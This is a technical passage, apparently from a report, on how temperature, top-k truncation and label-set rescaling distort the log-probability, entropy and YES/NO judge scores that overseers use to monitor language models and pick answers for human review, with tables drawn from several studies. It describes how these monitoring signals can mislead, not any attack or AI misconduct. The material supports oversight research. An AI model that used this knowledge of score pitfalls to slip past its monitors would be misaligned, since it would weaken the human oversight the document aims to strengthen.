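If a rule keeps a given set of tokens, each kept token ends up with probability pᵢ^β divided by the sum of pⱼ^β over that set, whether we apply the temperature before or after the cut. The order of steps can matter only if it changes which tokens the rule keeps.

Top-k depends only on rank, which temperature preserves, so it gives the same result in either order. Top-p depends on cumulative probabilities, which temperature changes, so the order can matter. Min-p compares the ratio of each probability to the highest one against a fraction f, and temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T. Applying min-p after temperature with a fraction f is therefore equivalent to applying it before with f^T. For example, a fraction of 0.1 applied after temperature is equivalent to about 0.01 applied before it at T = 2, and to about 0.32 at T = 0.5.

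The table gives the top token's final probability in the main example, with the number of tokens kept in parentheses.

| Settings | Cut first | Temperature first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20, T = 2 | 0.19 (20) | 0.19 (20) |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, T = 0.5 | 0.95 (7,520) | 1.00 (1) |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1, T = 2 | 1.00 (1) | 0.19 (20) |

In the last row, the same model with the same settings looks completely certain or quite unsure depending on which step runs first.

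*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) shows the same dependence on temperature in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As the temperature rose, top-p and min-p kept more irrelevant tokens, while top-k kept a fixed number of tokens. The paper's alternative sorts the logits and cuts at the steepest drop, giving more weight to drops near the top. Changing the temperature scales every gap between logits by the same factor, so the steepest drop stays in the same place.

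The proof covers only the steepest drop, though they present it as showing that temperature doesn't affect the method at all. The method also sets a minimum number of tokens, equal to a constant divided by the range of the logits. If the logits have already been divided by T, this minimum grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm avoids the problem by choosing the tokens before it applies the temperature. Top-p and min-p would be just as stable if developers used the same order.

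### A known temperature can be undone, a lost tail cannot

Raising each reported probability to the power T and rescaling reverses a known temperature. This recovers the original from a full distribution, apart from rounding, but from a rescaled top-k list it recovers only the rescaled list at T = 1. In the main example, the 0.19 at T = 2 goes back to 0.50 rather than 0.30 because the tail is still missing.

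If a list of top probabilities has not been rescaled, the tail mass is normally 1 minus their sum. After a temperature is applied, that difference is the tail mass at that temperature. At T = 2, the top twenty probabilities in the example add up to 0.04, leaving 0.96 in the tail. The overseer can't convert this to the tail mass at T = 1 without knowing how the 0.96 is divided among the tail tokens. Returning to T = 1 means squaring each probability and rescaling, and the squares of a few moderate probabilities add up to much more than the squares of many tiny ones. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the original tail mass could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.93, and the original top probability anywhere from 0.04 to 0.48. Probabilities recorded before the temperature was applied would have given both numbers directly.

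At T = 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token. This puts all the probability on that token, so the original probabilities can't be recovered from the resulting distribution.

### What serving software returns

The same program can report values from before or after these steps, depending on its version and settings.

The current version of vLLM reports log-probabilities from the model's raw output by default. According to its user guide, these do not reflect the probabilities used in sampling. When starting the program, an operator can choose raw or processed values, and either logits or log-probabilities. Processed values are taken after all other steps, including temperature, top-k and top-p. According to its sampler code, vLLM first records the raw values, then applies bans, biases and repetition penalties, then temperature, then min-p, and finally top-k and top-p. The "temperature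 first" column above therefore applies to vLLM.

According to a comment in the same code, the previous engine returned values computed after the penalties and temperature were applied. If an overseer's script ran at T = 0.5 with both versions, the main example's top probability would have dropped from 0.95 to 0.30 after the upgrade, with no change in the model. A threshold set on the old values would then send far more answers to review. At T = 0, the code avoids dividing by zero, so even the processed values are effectively those for T = 1.

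Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the documentation for its Transformers library, describes two outputs with confusingly similar names. "Scores" are the values after processing, and "logits" are the values before it. Both need a softmax to become probabilities. The page's opening example requests the scores and calls them "the prediction scores of the language modelling head". The word "processed" appears only in the detailed entries further down. Someone who copies the example and then turns on sampling with a temperature will get temperature-scaled values. An answer in *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends requesting both outputs, which lets an overseer compare the model's original distribution with the one used for sampling.

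Hosted interfaces are harder to check. In the haiku example earlier, the list came from before the top-p cut, and Moslonka and colleagues say that OpenAI's interface typically works from the raw logits. OpenAI's description of the log-probability field doesn't mention temperature. If an interface accepts a temperature and returns log-probabilities, an overseer can test whether temperature affects the returned values by sending the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 2 and comparing the log-odds of the top two tokens. The log-odds will halve if the values are computed after temperature is applied, and stay the same, apart from small variation between runs, if they are computed before.

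According to the same field description, the interface returns −9999.0 in place of the log-probability of any token outside the twenty most likely. A single such value in a 100-token answer lowers the average log-probability by about 100 nats. The value will appear more often at high temperatures, because the sampler draws more tokens from the tail. In the main example, 40% of draws fall outside the top twenty at T = 1 and 96% at T = 2. An overseer who averages log-probabilities should treat the value as missing data.

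### Temperature as a correction for overconfidence

Developers choose a sampling temperature by hand to make text more varied or more predictable. Overseers can use the same formula to correct scores that are too high or too low. They collect questions with known answers and find the T that minimizes the log loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the right answer. They then apply this T only when they read the scores. The two temperatures are independent, so a developer might sample at 0.5 from a model whose scores need a correction temperature of 2.

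The temperature T is easy to fit because it is a single number. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single minimum as long as the model got at least one question wrong. If it got them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, which pushes the probability of each top answer to 1. This can easily happen with a small sample, so they suggest not letting T go below 1. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the model's top answer. It therefore doesn't affect accuracy, which is much of its appeal.

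A fitted temperature may not carry over to other questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the calibration error of four open models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature either on questions of the same kind or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses.

| Model | ECE without correction | T fitted on similar questions | T fitted on Alpaca |
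|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

Two of the four models were worse calibrated with the temperature fitted on Alpaca than with no correction. Alpaca differs from the test in both subject and format, since its answers are free text rather than single letters, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the problem. Either way, an overseer has to fit T on the kind of question the monitor will be used for.

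### When there is little left to repair

A stronger objection is that temperature cannot recover information that is no longer in the scores, as Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They asked models from five companies to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and read the probabilities of the four letters. After instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, many models put nearly all the probability on a single letter on almost every question. They call this polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among models that reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were also polarized, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out.

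Scores can be extreme without having lost information. With two options, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 look alike, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2, and a temperature of 5 turns them into 0.80 and 0.86. Temperature can therefore spread out bunched scores if the interface reports enough digits. The wider spread is useful only if answers with higher log-odds are more likely to be right. Müller and colleagues report AUROC, which measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, but they concentrate on calibration and do not use AUROC to judge the methods.

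The large improvements that Jin and colleagues got from similar questions don't prove that the scores are useful either. If a model is right 60% of the time, a correction that pulls every score to about 0.60 brings the ECE close to zero, but an overseer can no longer use the scores to choose which answers to review. Müller and colleagues warn about the same weakness in ECE. An overseer should check AUROC before fitting a temperature and, if it is close to 0.5, look for a different score.

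### Entropy calibration

At the fitted temperature, the model's average entropy equals its log loss, because the slope of the log loss is zero there. The model is then as uncertain on average as its results justify. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies the same equality for long texts. It defines a model as entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates matches its log loss on human-written text.

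The tests covered four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems. Before instruction tuning, the models' entropy per token started near the log loss and rose as the text got longer, while the log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The likely cause is that errors accumulate, since a model that writes one odd token has to continue from it and becomes less certain. Larger models did little better on prose, though they improved on code. An overseer's entropy threshold may therefore suit the first paragraph of a long text but flag too much of the last.

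Lowering the temperature reduces entropy but can raise log loss. Suppose that in the main example the model's distribution at T = 1 exactly matches what people write. Its entropy and log loss are then both 5.66. At T = 0.5, the entropy drops to 0.35 but the log loss rises to 8.96, because the model now gives almost no probability to the rare tokens, which people still use 40% of the time. Cutting to twenty tokens makes the log loss infinite. Cao and colleagues accordingly group temperature reduction with top-k, top-p and min-p as methods that improve text by giving up coverage of what people might write.

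In theory, applying a temperature to whole texts could match the entropy to the log loss without raising the log loss, but this would require the impossible sum over all texts. Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient method exists if one can train a predictor of how much entropy will follow each possible next token, though they consider their procedure impractical. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy and raises log loss, and in the largest models they tested it overshot, leaving the entropy below the log loss.

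## How much probability is missing in practice, and does it matter?

On average, a list of the twenty most likely tokens leaves out between 0.02% and 5% of the probability, depending on the model and the text. At individual token positions, it can leave out much more.

Shapiro and colleagues, who developed the HALT detector, made the broadest measurement. Across 12 models, the most likely token accounted for 57–65% of the probability, the top five for 88–98%, and the top twenty for 95–99.7%. In most of their experiments, apparently including this one, they ran existing responses through each model and recorded its predictions at every token, so the models were mostly processing text they had not generated.

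In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) collected 140 open-ended completions written by models, with 1,000 tokens listed at each position. At about one position in five, more than 1% of the probability fell outside the top twenty tokens. The documentation for logprobe, Sneiderman's program for checking files of log-probabilities, gives the missing probability for several individual responses.

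Qiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the smallest average missing probability in *Beyond Parallel Blindness*. They study a way of speeding up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens ahead. Testing it on DeepSeek-V4-Pro required using an interface that lists only twenty tokens, so they checked how much probability the lists left out. They sampled 120 starting points in arithmetic, code, general instructions and chat.

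| Source | Model and text | Tokens listed | Missing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues | 12 models, existing responses | 20 | 0.3–5%, depending on the model |
| Sneiderman | open-ended completions | 20 | over 1% for one token in five |
| logprobe | GPT-4o mini, creative writing | 20 | 1.15% on average |
| Qiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mixed tasks | 20 | 0.022% on average |
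| Moslonka and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.1, short answers | 10 | under 0.01% for half of tokens |
| logprobe | GPT-4o mini, factual answer | 5 | 0.10% on average |
| logprobe | GPT-4o mini, code | 5 | about 0% |
| logprobe | GPT-2, nine tokens | 5 | 30% on average |

### Why the figures differ

The amount of missing probability depends most on the task. A model has few sensible ways to continue code or a factual answer, but many ways to continue a story. At every list length Sneiderman tried, open-ended text had about 100 times as much missing probability as multiple-choice answers.

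The amount of missing probability also depends on the model. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had no instruction tuning, and instruction tuning lowers entropy. The 30% figure for GPT-2 also comes from only nine tokens, two of which had more than half of their probability outside the top five. The source of the text may matter as well. When a model processes a response it would not have written, it gives some of the words low probability, and its predictions for the next word may be more spread out.

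The median and the average also summarize missing probability differently. If 51 tokens out of 100 lose nothing and the other 49 lose half their probability, the median loss is zero but the average is about 25%. An average can also hide larger losses at some tokens. GPT-4o mini's creative writing has an average loss of 1.15%, but if one token in five accounted for all of it, those tokens would lose nearly 6% on average.

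Uncertainty tends to be concentrated in a minority of contexts. Qiang and colleagues measured how much a drafting model loses by not knowing which token the large model has just chosen. In a test on Qwen3-4B, two-thirds of the contexts contributed only 0.4% of the total loss at the second drafted token, while the most uncertain tenth contributed 60%. This loss measures branching rather than tail mass, but a short list is also likely to omit the most probability in contexts with many plausible continuations. An overseer who has raw lists can compute the missing probability for every token and should look at the worst cases as well as the average.

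### Multiple-choice answers lose almost nothing

To find out whether truncation affects calibration, an auditor can compute the ECE from the full distribution and again from the truncated one. The usual significance test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero. If they don't, the sample may just be too small to reveal a difference, so the auditor can't conclude that the two scores agree.

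Suppose we measure a difference in ECE of 0.01 on 50 questions, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.06. The difference isn't significant, but the true value could be as large as 0.06. A difference of 0.004 measured on 50,000 questions, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.005, would be significant but probably too small to matter.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore uses an equivalence test known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It works as follows:

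1. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses the largest difference that would be acceptable, here an ECE of 0.02.
2. One test asks whether the data rule out a difference of +0.02 or more.
3. The other asks whether they rule out a difference of −0.02 or less.
4. If both answers are yes, the auditor can conclude that the true difference lies within the margin.

At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The first invented audit above fails this test and the second passes, so neither would be misread. To get the interval, auditors score the same questions both ways, then redraw the set of questions at random many times and recompute the difference each time. Using the same questions for both scores keeps differences in difficulty from adding noise to the comparison.

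The audit applied this test to four models answering four-choice questions. Truncation changed the ECE by at most 0.00006, less than 1/300 of the margin, and all four models passed. Sneiderman describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same experiment, with the same margin and number of models. In that version, the lists ranged from one token to about 99,000, and the calibration error stopped changing once they included five tokens. The two accounts probably share their data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

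The result follows from how these tests compute the confidence score, which is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total for all four letters. If all four are on the list, truncation doesn't change the score. If one is missing, the score changes by at most that letter's share of the total. Suppose A has 0.90, B 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.0001. Leaving out D raises the score for A from 0.9090 to 0.9091. The change can be larger when the four letters together hold little of the probability, but that is a problem with label-set normalization.

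Even long lists of tokens can omit permitted answer letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used lists of 200 tokens, which contained every permitted letter in 98.0% of examples from SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, but in only 78.6% of those from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options. The missing letters had so little probability that truncation had only a minor effect, smaller than that of label-set normalization.

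An overseer can check this without the full distribution. A missing token's probability must lie between zero and that of the least likely token on the list, so the overseer can compute a score at both extremes. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for five OpenAI models that rated statements with one of six digits, some of which were missing from the top twenty tokens. Even for GPT-4.1 Nano, the most affected model, the study's two summary scores changed by less than 0.004. These scores are averages over many ratings, so individual ratings may have changed more.

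### Larger effects than truncation

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* also reports three other comparisons on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), with a margin of 0.015. All three were inconclusive. In the one that changed the temperature, the interval excluded zero, so the data showed the direction of the effect but not whether it was small enough to ignore.

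A rough calculation shows why 198 questions were too few. Even if the average difference were zero, the interval would fit inside the margin only if the per-question differences had a standard deviation below about 0.13. Truncation easily meets that condition because it hardly changes any answer's score. Changing the temperature can change some scores a lot, so testing its effect requires a larger sample.

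The largest effect in the audit came from the way an analyst combines the scores of several tokens into one score for an answer. Sneiderman compared five methods. Applied to the haiku opening "Soft paws on" from earlier, they give:

| Method | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole sequence | 0.07 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.17 |
| Geometric mean | 0.41 |
| First token only | 0.41 |
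| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 |

In the audit, the choice of method for combining scores changed a model's ECE by 0.15 to 0.29, thousands of times as much as truncation did on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is a little unfair to truncation, because combining scores matters only for answers of several tokens and the truncation test used single letters. Across the 11 models that Sneiderman tested, ECE ranged from 0.066 to 0.564. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.3-70B had an average confidence of 91% but was right only 39% of the time, and a longer list of tokens would not have corrected that overconfidence.

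### Does 95% coverage make entropy accurate?

Calibration on multiple-choice questions depends on a few likely tokens, but entropy depends on the whole distribution. Shapiro and colleagues argue that because the top twenty tokens hold 95–99.7% of the probability, features such as entropy "closely approximate their full-vocabulary counterparts". This approximation is reasonable when those tokens hold 99.7% of the probability, but not when they hold only 95%.

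The table gives the error in rescaled entropy for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The limits come from the formulas derived earlier, −ln(1 − ε) and H₂(ε) + ε ln|V|. In the example, one token has 63% of the kept probability, nineteen others share the rest equally, and the tail is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens.

| Coverage | Smallest possible error | Upper bound | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
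| 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The rescaled entropy in the example is 1.74 nats in every row. At 95% coverage the true value is 2.31 nats, so the rescaled value is about a quarter too low. At 99.7% coverage it is 2% too low. The upper bound also applies to averages, so a model with an average coverage of 95% can't have an average error above 0.79 nats. The error can be larger at individual tokens with heavier tails.

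Moslonka and colleagues get a tighter bound on the missing entropy by assuming that the tail contains few tokens. Their sampler never drew a token ranked below 50, so they spread the missing probability over only the ranks from the end of the list to 50. For a list of twenty tokens and a tail of 5%, the omitted entropy terms then total at most 0.32 nats, compared with 0.75 for the whole vocabulary. But the log-probabilities they read come from the raw logits, which the sampler's cutoff doesn't affect. The tighter bound is therefore correct for the sampler's distribution but not for the model's own.

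The "entropy bias" that logprobe prints is also easy to misread. The program computes entropy from the listed tokens with and without rescaling, then reports the difference, which is 0.26 nats for the nine GPT-2 tokens (printed as 0.374 bits). Neither entropy value includes the tail. With 30% of the probability missing on average, the rescaled entropy must be at least 0.36 nats too low, so the printed bias understates the error.

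### What detectors lose

An inaccurate entropy can still be useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested this by computing the entropy at each token of an answer, summarizing the values with statistics such as the maximum, and measuring how well each statistic predicted whether the answer was right. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, it did this twice, once with the top twenty tokens and once with the full vocabulary.

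The AUROC typically changed by about 0.002. It changed by less than 0.01 for statistics that describe the level or spread of the entropies. The largest changes, about 0.03, were for skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution of entropies and depend heavily on a few extreme values. These changes occurred on two sets of difficult mathematics problems, where the truncated version did slightly better. This is the best evidence that truncation does little harm to detection, although it covers only one model and only mathematics.

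Shapiro and colleagues instead trained their detector on lists of different lengths. They report F1 averaged over the hallucinated and the sound responses. F1 falls when a detector misses hallucinations and when it raises false alarms. Random guessing in proportion to how common each kind of response is would score 0.507.

| Log-probabilities per token | Probability covered | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
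| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 15 | 94–99% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

Using one log-probability per token gives about half the improvement over guessing that using twenty gives. Tokens ranked 11 to 20 add little probability but still raise the score by 0.012. Longer lists might help a little more. Shapiro and colleagues describe performance as saturating near twenty, but their comparison stops there, and going from 15 to 20 helped more than going from 10 to 15.

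Their analysis of which inputs the detector relies on seems to support this. The log-probabilities at positions 4, 15 and 17 of the list ranked above the chosen token's in importance. However, the method may exaggerate the importance of unlikely tokens, because it multiplies the detector's sensitivity to an input by the size of that input, and unlikely tokens have large negative log-probabilities.

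The detector's input includes the raw log-probabilities, so unlike an overseer who looks only at rescaled entropy, it can work out how much probability is missing. Its good results therefore don't show that rescaled entropy alone would be enough. When Shapiro and colleagues averaged the rescaled entropy over each response and set a threshold on the average, the F1 was only 0.329, about what a detector would get by giving every response the same label. Truncation may not be the cause, since averaging also discards information about where in the response the model was uncertain.

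Meng and colleagues' bound can't guarantee the right order of hints. They found a rank correlation of 0.68 between their truncated entropy scores and each hint's effect on accuracy, which supports using the truncated scores. But they didn't compare these scores with the full entropy, so the result doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from truncation.

### When the top tokens change from one step to the next

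Some monitors compare the distributions at successive tokens to detect when a model starts to go wrong. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for distributions with no tokens in common.

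They compute the JSD from rescaled lists of the top fifty tokens and point out that this can exaggerate a change. Suppose two successive positions both look like the main example, with 60% of the probability on twenty tokens and 40% on a tail of 10,000. If the two top-twenty lists share no tokens but the tails are identical, the JSD of the full distributions is 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.42. Cutting each distribution to its top twenty tokens and rescaling removes the shared tail and raises the JSD to its maximum of ln 2 = 0.69.

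Truncation can also make the reading too low. If the top twenty are the same but the tails have no tokens in common, the full JSD is 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.28, while the truncated JSD is 0. An overseer therefore can't correct the reading by assuming it is always too high.

Chen and colleagues add the JSD to the entropy at each token and use the highest sum in an answer to predict whether the answer is wrong. On 300 school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.650 for entropy alone and 0.511, close to guessing, for the JSD alone. They suggest that the JSD can't distinguish between answers because truncation pushes it so close to its maximum.

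That explanation is plausible but unproven. When a model is nearly certain of one word and then nearly certain of a different one, the JSD is close to 0.69 even if it is computed from the full distributions. This is common in ordinary text, so the highest JSD in an answer would often be near the maximum without truncation. Chen and colleagues recorded full distributions for 100 answers, but they used them to study when the signal peaks, not to test this explanation.

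Lengthening the list made little difference to the combined score. On the 300 problems, the AUROC rose from 0.626 with 10 tokens to 0.635 with 20 and 0.657 with 50. In a larger test of six models on 1,319 problems, going from 20 tokens to 100 changed the AUROC by at most 0.012, and for one model it fell slightly.

### Training on truncated lists

In the cases discussed so far, truncation affects only what an overseer reads. It can also change a model's own probabilities if developers train the model on truncated lists, as happens in distillation. Storing the teacher's full distribution for every token of a large training set takes too much space, so developers may save only the top k probabilities.

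In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on calibration. They trained 300-million-parameter students on lists of different lengths from a well-calibrated 3-billion-parameter teacher. They then repeated part of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher. The table gives the ECE of the students' next-token predictions.

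| Tokens kept | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.106 | – |
| 5 | 0.077 | – |
| 12 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25 | 0.032 | – |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.011 | – |
| All | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The students trained on short lists were overconfident, and the training objective explains why. Write pᵢ for the teacher's probability of token i and qᵢ for the student's. For a kept token, the gradient that training applies to the student's logit is

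(1 − ε) qᵢ − pᵢ

Training stops changing a kept token's logit when the gradient for that logit is zero, which happens at qᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − ε). The student therefore learns the rescaled probability, even if the developers never rescaled the list. A discarded token has a target of zero, so training keeps lowering its probability.

Anshumann and colleagues compare the truncated list with the student's full distribution, which penalizes any probability the student puts in the tail. Khanbayov and Kurban's objective, by contrast, put no constraint on the tail mass, so their student ended up with a heavier tail than its teacher. Training on truncated lists can therefore make a student either overconfident or underconfident, depending on the objective.

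This bias can be avoided. Treating the tail as one extra category reduced the smaller student's ECE to 0.004 with fifty tokens. Anshumann and colleagues prefer to save tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution instead of the most likely ones. Rare tokens then appear in the saved data roughly in proportion to their probability, so over many examples the student learns from the whole distribution. With an average of 12 different tokens per position, this gave an ECE of 0.008 for the smaller student and 0.002 for the larger one, about the same as training on the full distribution.

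An overseer can't remove this kind of overconfidence by asking for a longer list, because the student's full distribution is itself overconfident. A fitted temperature may reduce it, but only on average, since the inflation factor 1/(1 − ε) varies across positions.

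## What happens when a monitor's score is rescaled over the permitted answers?

Overseers usually apply label-set normalization to the answers of a YES/NO judge:

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Dividing top and bottom by P(YES) gives

s = 1 / (1 + P(NO)/P(YES))

so the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, or equivalently on their log-odds. It does not depend on their sum, which we can call the label mass.

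| P(YES) | P(NO) | Label mass | Other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The overseer reads 83% YES in both rows, although in the first row the judge put 94% of its probability on outputs other than YES or NO. If the judge kept writing and reached a verdict later, the chance of a YES could be from 5% to 99% in the first row, but only from 80% to 84% in the second.

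Label mass can be low for several reasons. The judge may be about to write "Yes" with a different spelling or spacing, which makes it a different token. It may be about to explain its reasoning before giving its verdict. It may also be refusing to answer or about to write that the question has no clear answer, which an overseer would want to know.

A simple fix for the spelling problem is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each answer. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) does this and checks how much the choice of tokens matters. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 765 tokens match a loose rule for NO, including " not" and " November". Switching between the loose rule and exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011, presumably because the extra tokens have little probability when the judge is about to give a verdict.

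### The effect on calibration

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (last revised December 2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee compared raw and rescaled confidence in five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on three text-classification tasks and two multiple-choice exams, using five versions of the prompt for each, which gave 125 combinations with 500 examples in each. For every combination, they computed the ECE both from the raw probability of the model's answer and from that probability divided by the total probability of all valid answers.

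The two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The largest difference was 0.825, for Mistral-7B classifying film reviews with a changed output format, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after rescaling. Rescaling never lowers a score, so the raw error must have been almost entirely underconfidence. The model was usually right, but it assigned very little probability to its answer as a first token.

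| Prompt | Mean difference in ECE | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.596 |
| Instruction placed before the input | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.502 |
| Three worked examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 0.655 |
| Changed output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 0.825 |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 0.501 |

These figures mix two definitions of the model's answer, as Karmakar and Chatterjee point out. One rule picked the answer whose confidence they measured, and a stricter rule decided whether the model was right. The two rules gave different results when a model wrote out its reasoning. When the same rule is used for both, the mean difference falls to 0.114 and the median to 0.017, though the largest rises slightly, to 0.894. Rescaling hardly changes the ECE in half of the combinations, but in 18% it still changes it by more than 0.20.

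These are absolute differences, so they don't show which version was better calibrated. Rescaling improves calibration when raw scores are too low and worsens it when they are already high enough. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its answer, 0.05 to the other permitted answers combined and 0.35 to other tokens, and is right 60% of the time. The raw score is calibrated, but the rescaled score of 0.92 is far too high. Rescaled scores can be poorly calibrated in practice. On MMLU-Pro, the harder of the two exams, their average ECE ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B.

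### Which version to report

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the rescaled score. A raw score also reflects how much probability the model puts on spaces, punctuation and opening words, which depends on the prompt and has little to do with the question. Two teams testing the same model with different prompts could therefore get very different raw scores even if the model's preference between the answers was the same.

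After rescaling, the highest score can't fall below 0.5 with two options or 0.1 with ten, so a model that is guessing looks five times as confident on the first task as on the second. This weakens the argument that rescaling makes tasks with different numbers of options comparable.

They suggest that researchers also report, where space permits, how much the ECE changes under the other definition. That is enough for a benchmark, but the overseer of a monitor needs the label mass for each answer. The overseer already has this number because it is the denominator of the rescaled score, and multiplying the score by it recovers the raw probability. A sudden fall in label mass after a prompt change would also show that the judge has started to open its replies differently, a shift that can be completely invisible in the rescaled score.

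When a judge reasons before answering, its first token is the wrong place to look for a verdict. The same mistake can ruin a measurement of accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the five models to reason before answering questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, then looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. This gave an accuracy of 14%. When they added "Final answer:" to the same reasoning and made the models produce one letter, accuracy was 81%.

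Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, read confidence in a similar way. They have instruction-tuned models write out their reasoning, then add a phrase that calls for an option letter and rescale the options' probabilities at that point. This makes a high label mass much more likely, but it doesn't make the scores calibrated. On a corrected version of the MMLU exam, three instruction-tuned models had an ECE between 0.13 and 0.25, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 for the versions without instruction tuning, which answered directly.

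### A fixed review budget needs only the ranking

Gulati and Wunder tested using the judge's score to choose which answers a person should check. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Each model then judged its own answers, and the rescaled probability of YES served as its confidence that an answer was right.

When the review budget is fixed, only the order of the scores affects which answers are reviewed, as the five-answer example showed. Any strictly increasing function of the scores, such as squaring them, leaves the same answers at the bottom, so Gulati and Wunder don't report calibration.

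However, rescaling over the labels can change how answers rank, because the total probability on the labels differs between answers. Suppose the judge gives YES 0.05 and NO 0.01 for one answer, and YES 0.60 and NO 0.30 for another. The first answer is more doubtful by the raw probability of YES, but the second is more doubtful after rescaling, with a score of 0.67 against 0.83. Gulati and Wunder use only rescaled scores, and Karmakar and Chatterjee compare only calibration, so neither study shows which ranking catches more errors.

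Truncation hardly affected the ranking. When Gulati and Wunder recomputed the scores from the twenty most likely tokens, AUROC changed by at most 0.00009. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither label in the top twenty, and in four of the six experiments none did. The result is consistent with the equivalence-test audit of multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't show that the label mass was high, because labels with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 would usually be among the top twenty too.

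Depending on the experiment, between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. An overseer who rounded to two decimal places would reduce these to six values and have to break most ties at random. The small differences are worth keeping. Using only the judge's YES or NO verdict instead of its probability lowered AUROC by roughly 0.15 to 0.29.

### What a probe adds

Gulati and Wunder also trained a probe, made of small neural networks, to predict from the judge's internal activity whether an answer was right. They recorded the activity of 32 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, at the point where the judge gives its verdict. The table compares the probe with the judge's score when a reviewer checks 5% of the answers. The ceiling is the share of errors the reviewer would catch if every checked answer were wrong.

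| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Ceiling at 5% | Errors caught, judge | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 61.7% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 27.9% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 27.2% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 18.5% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

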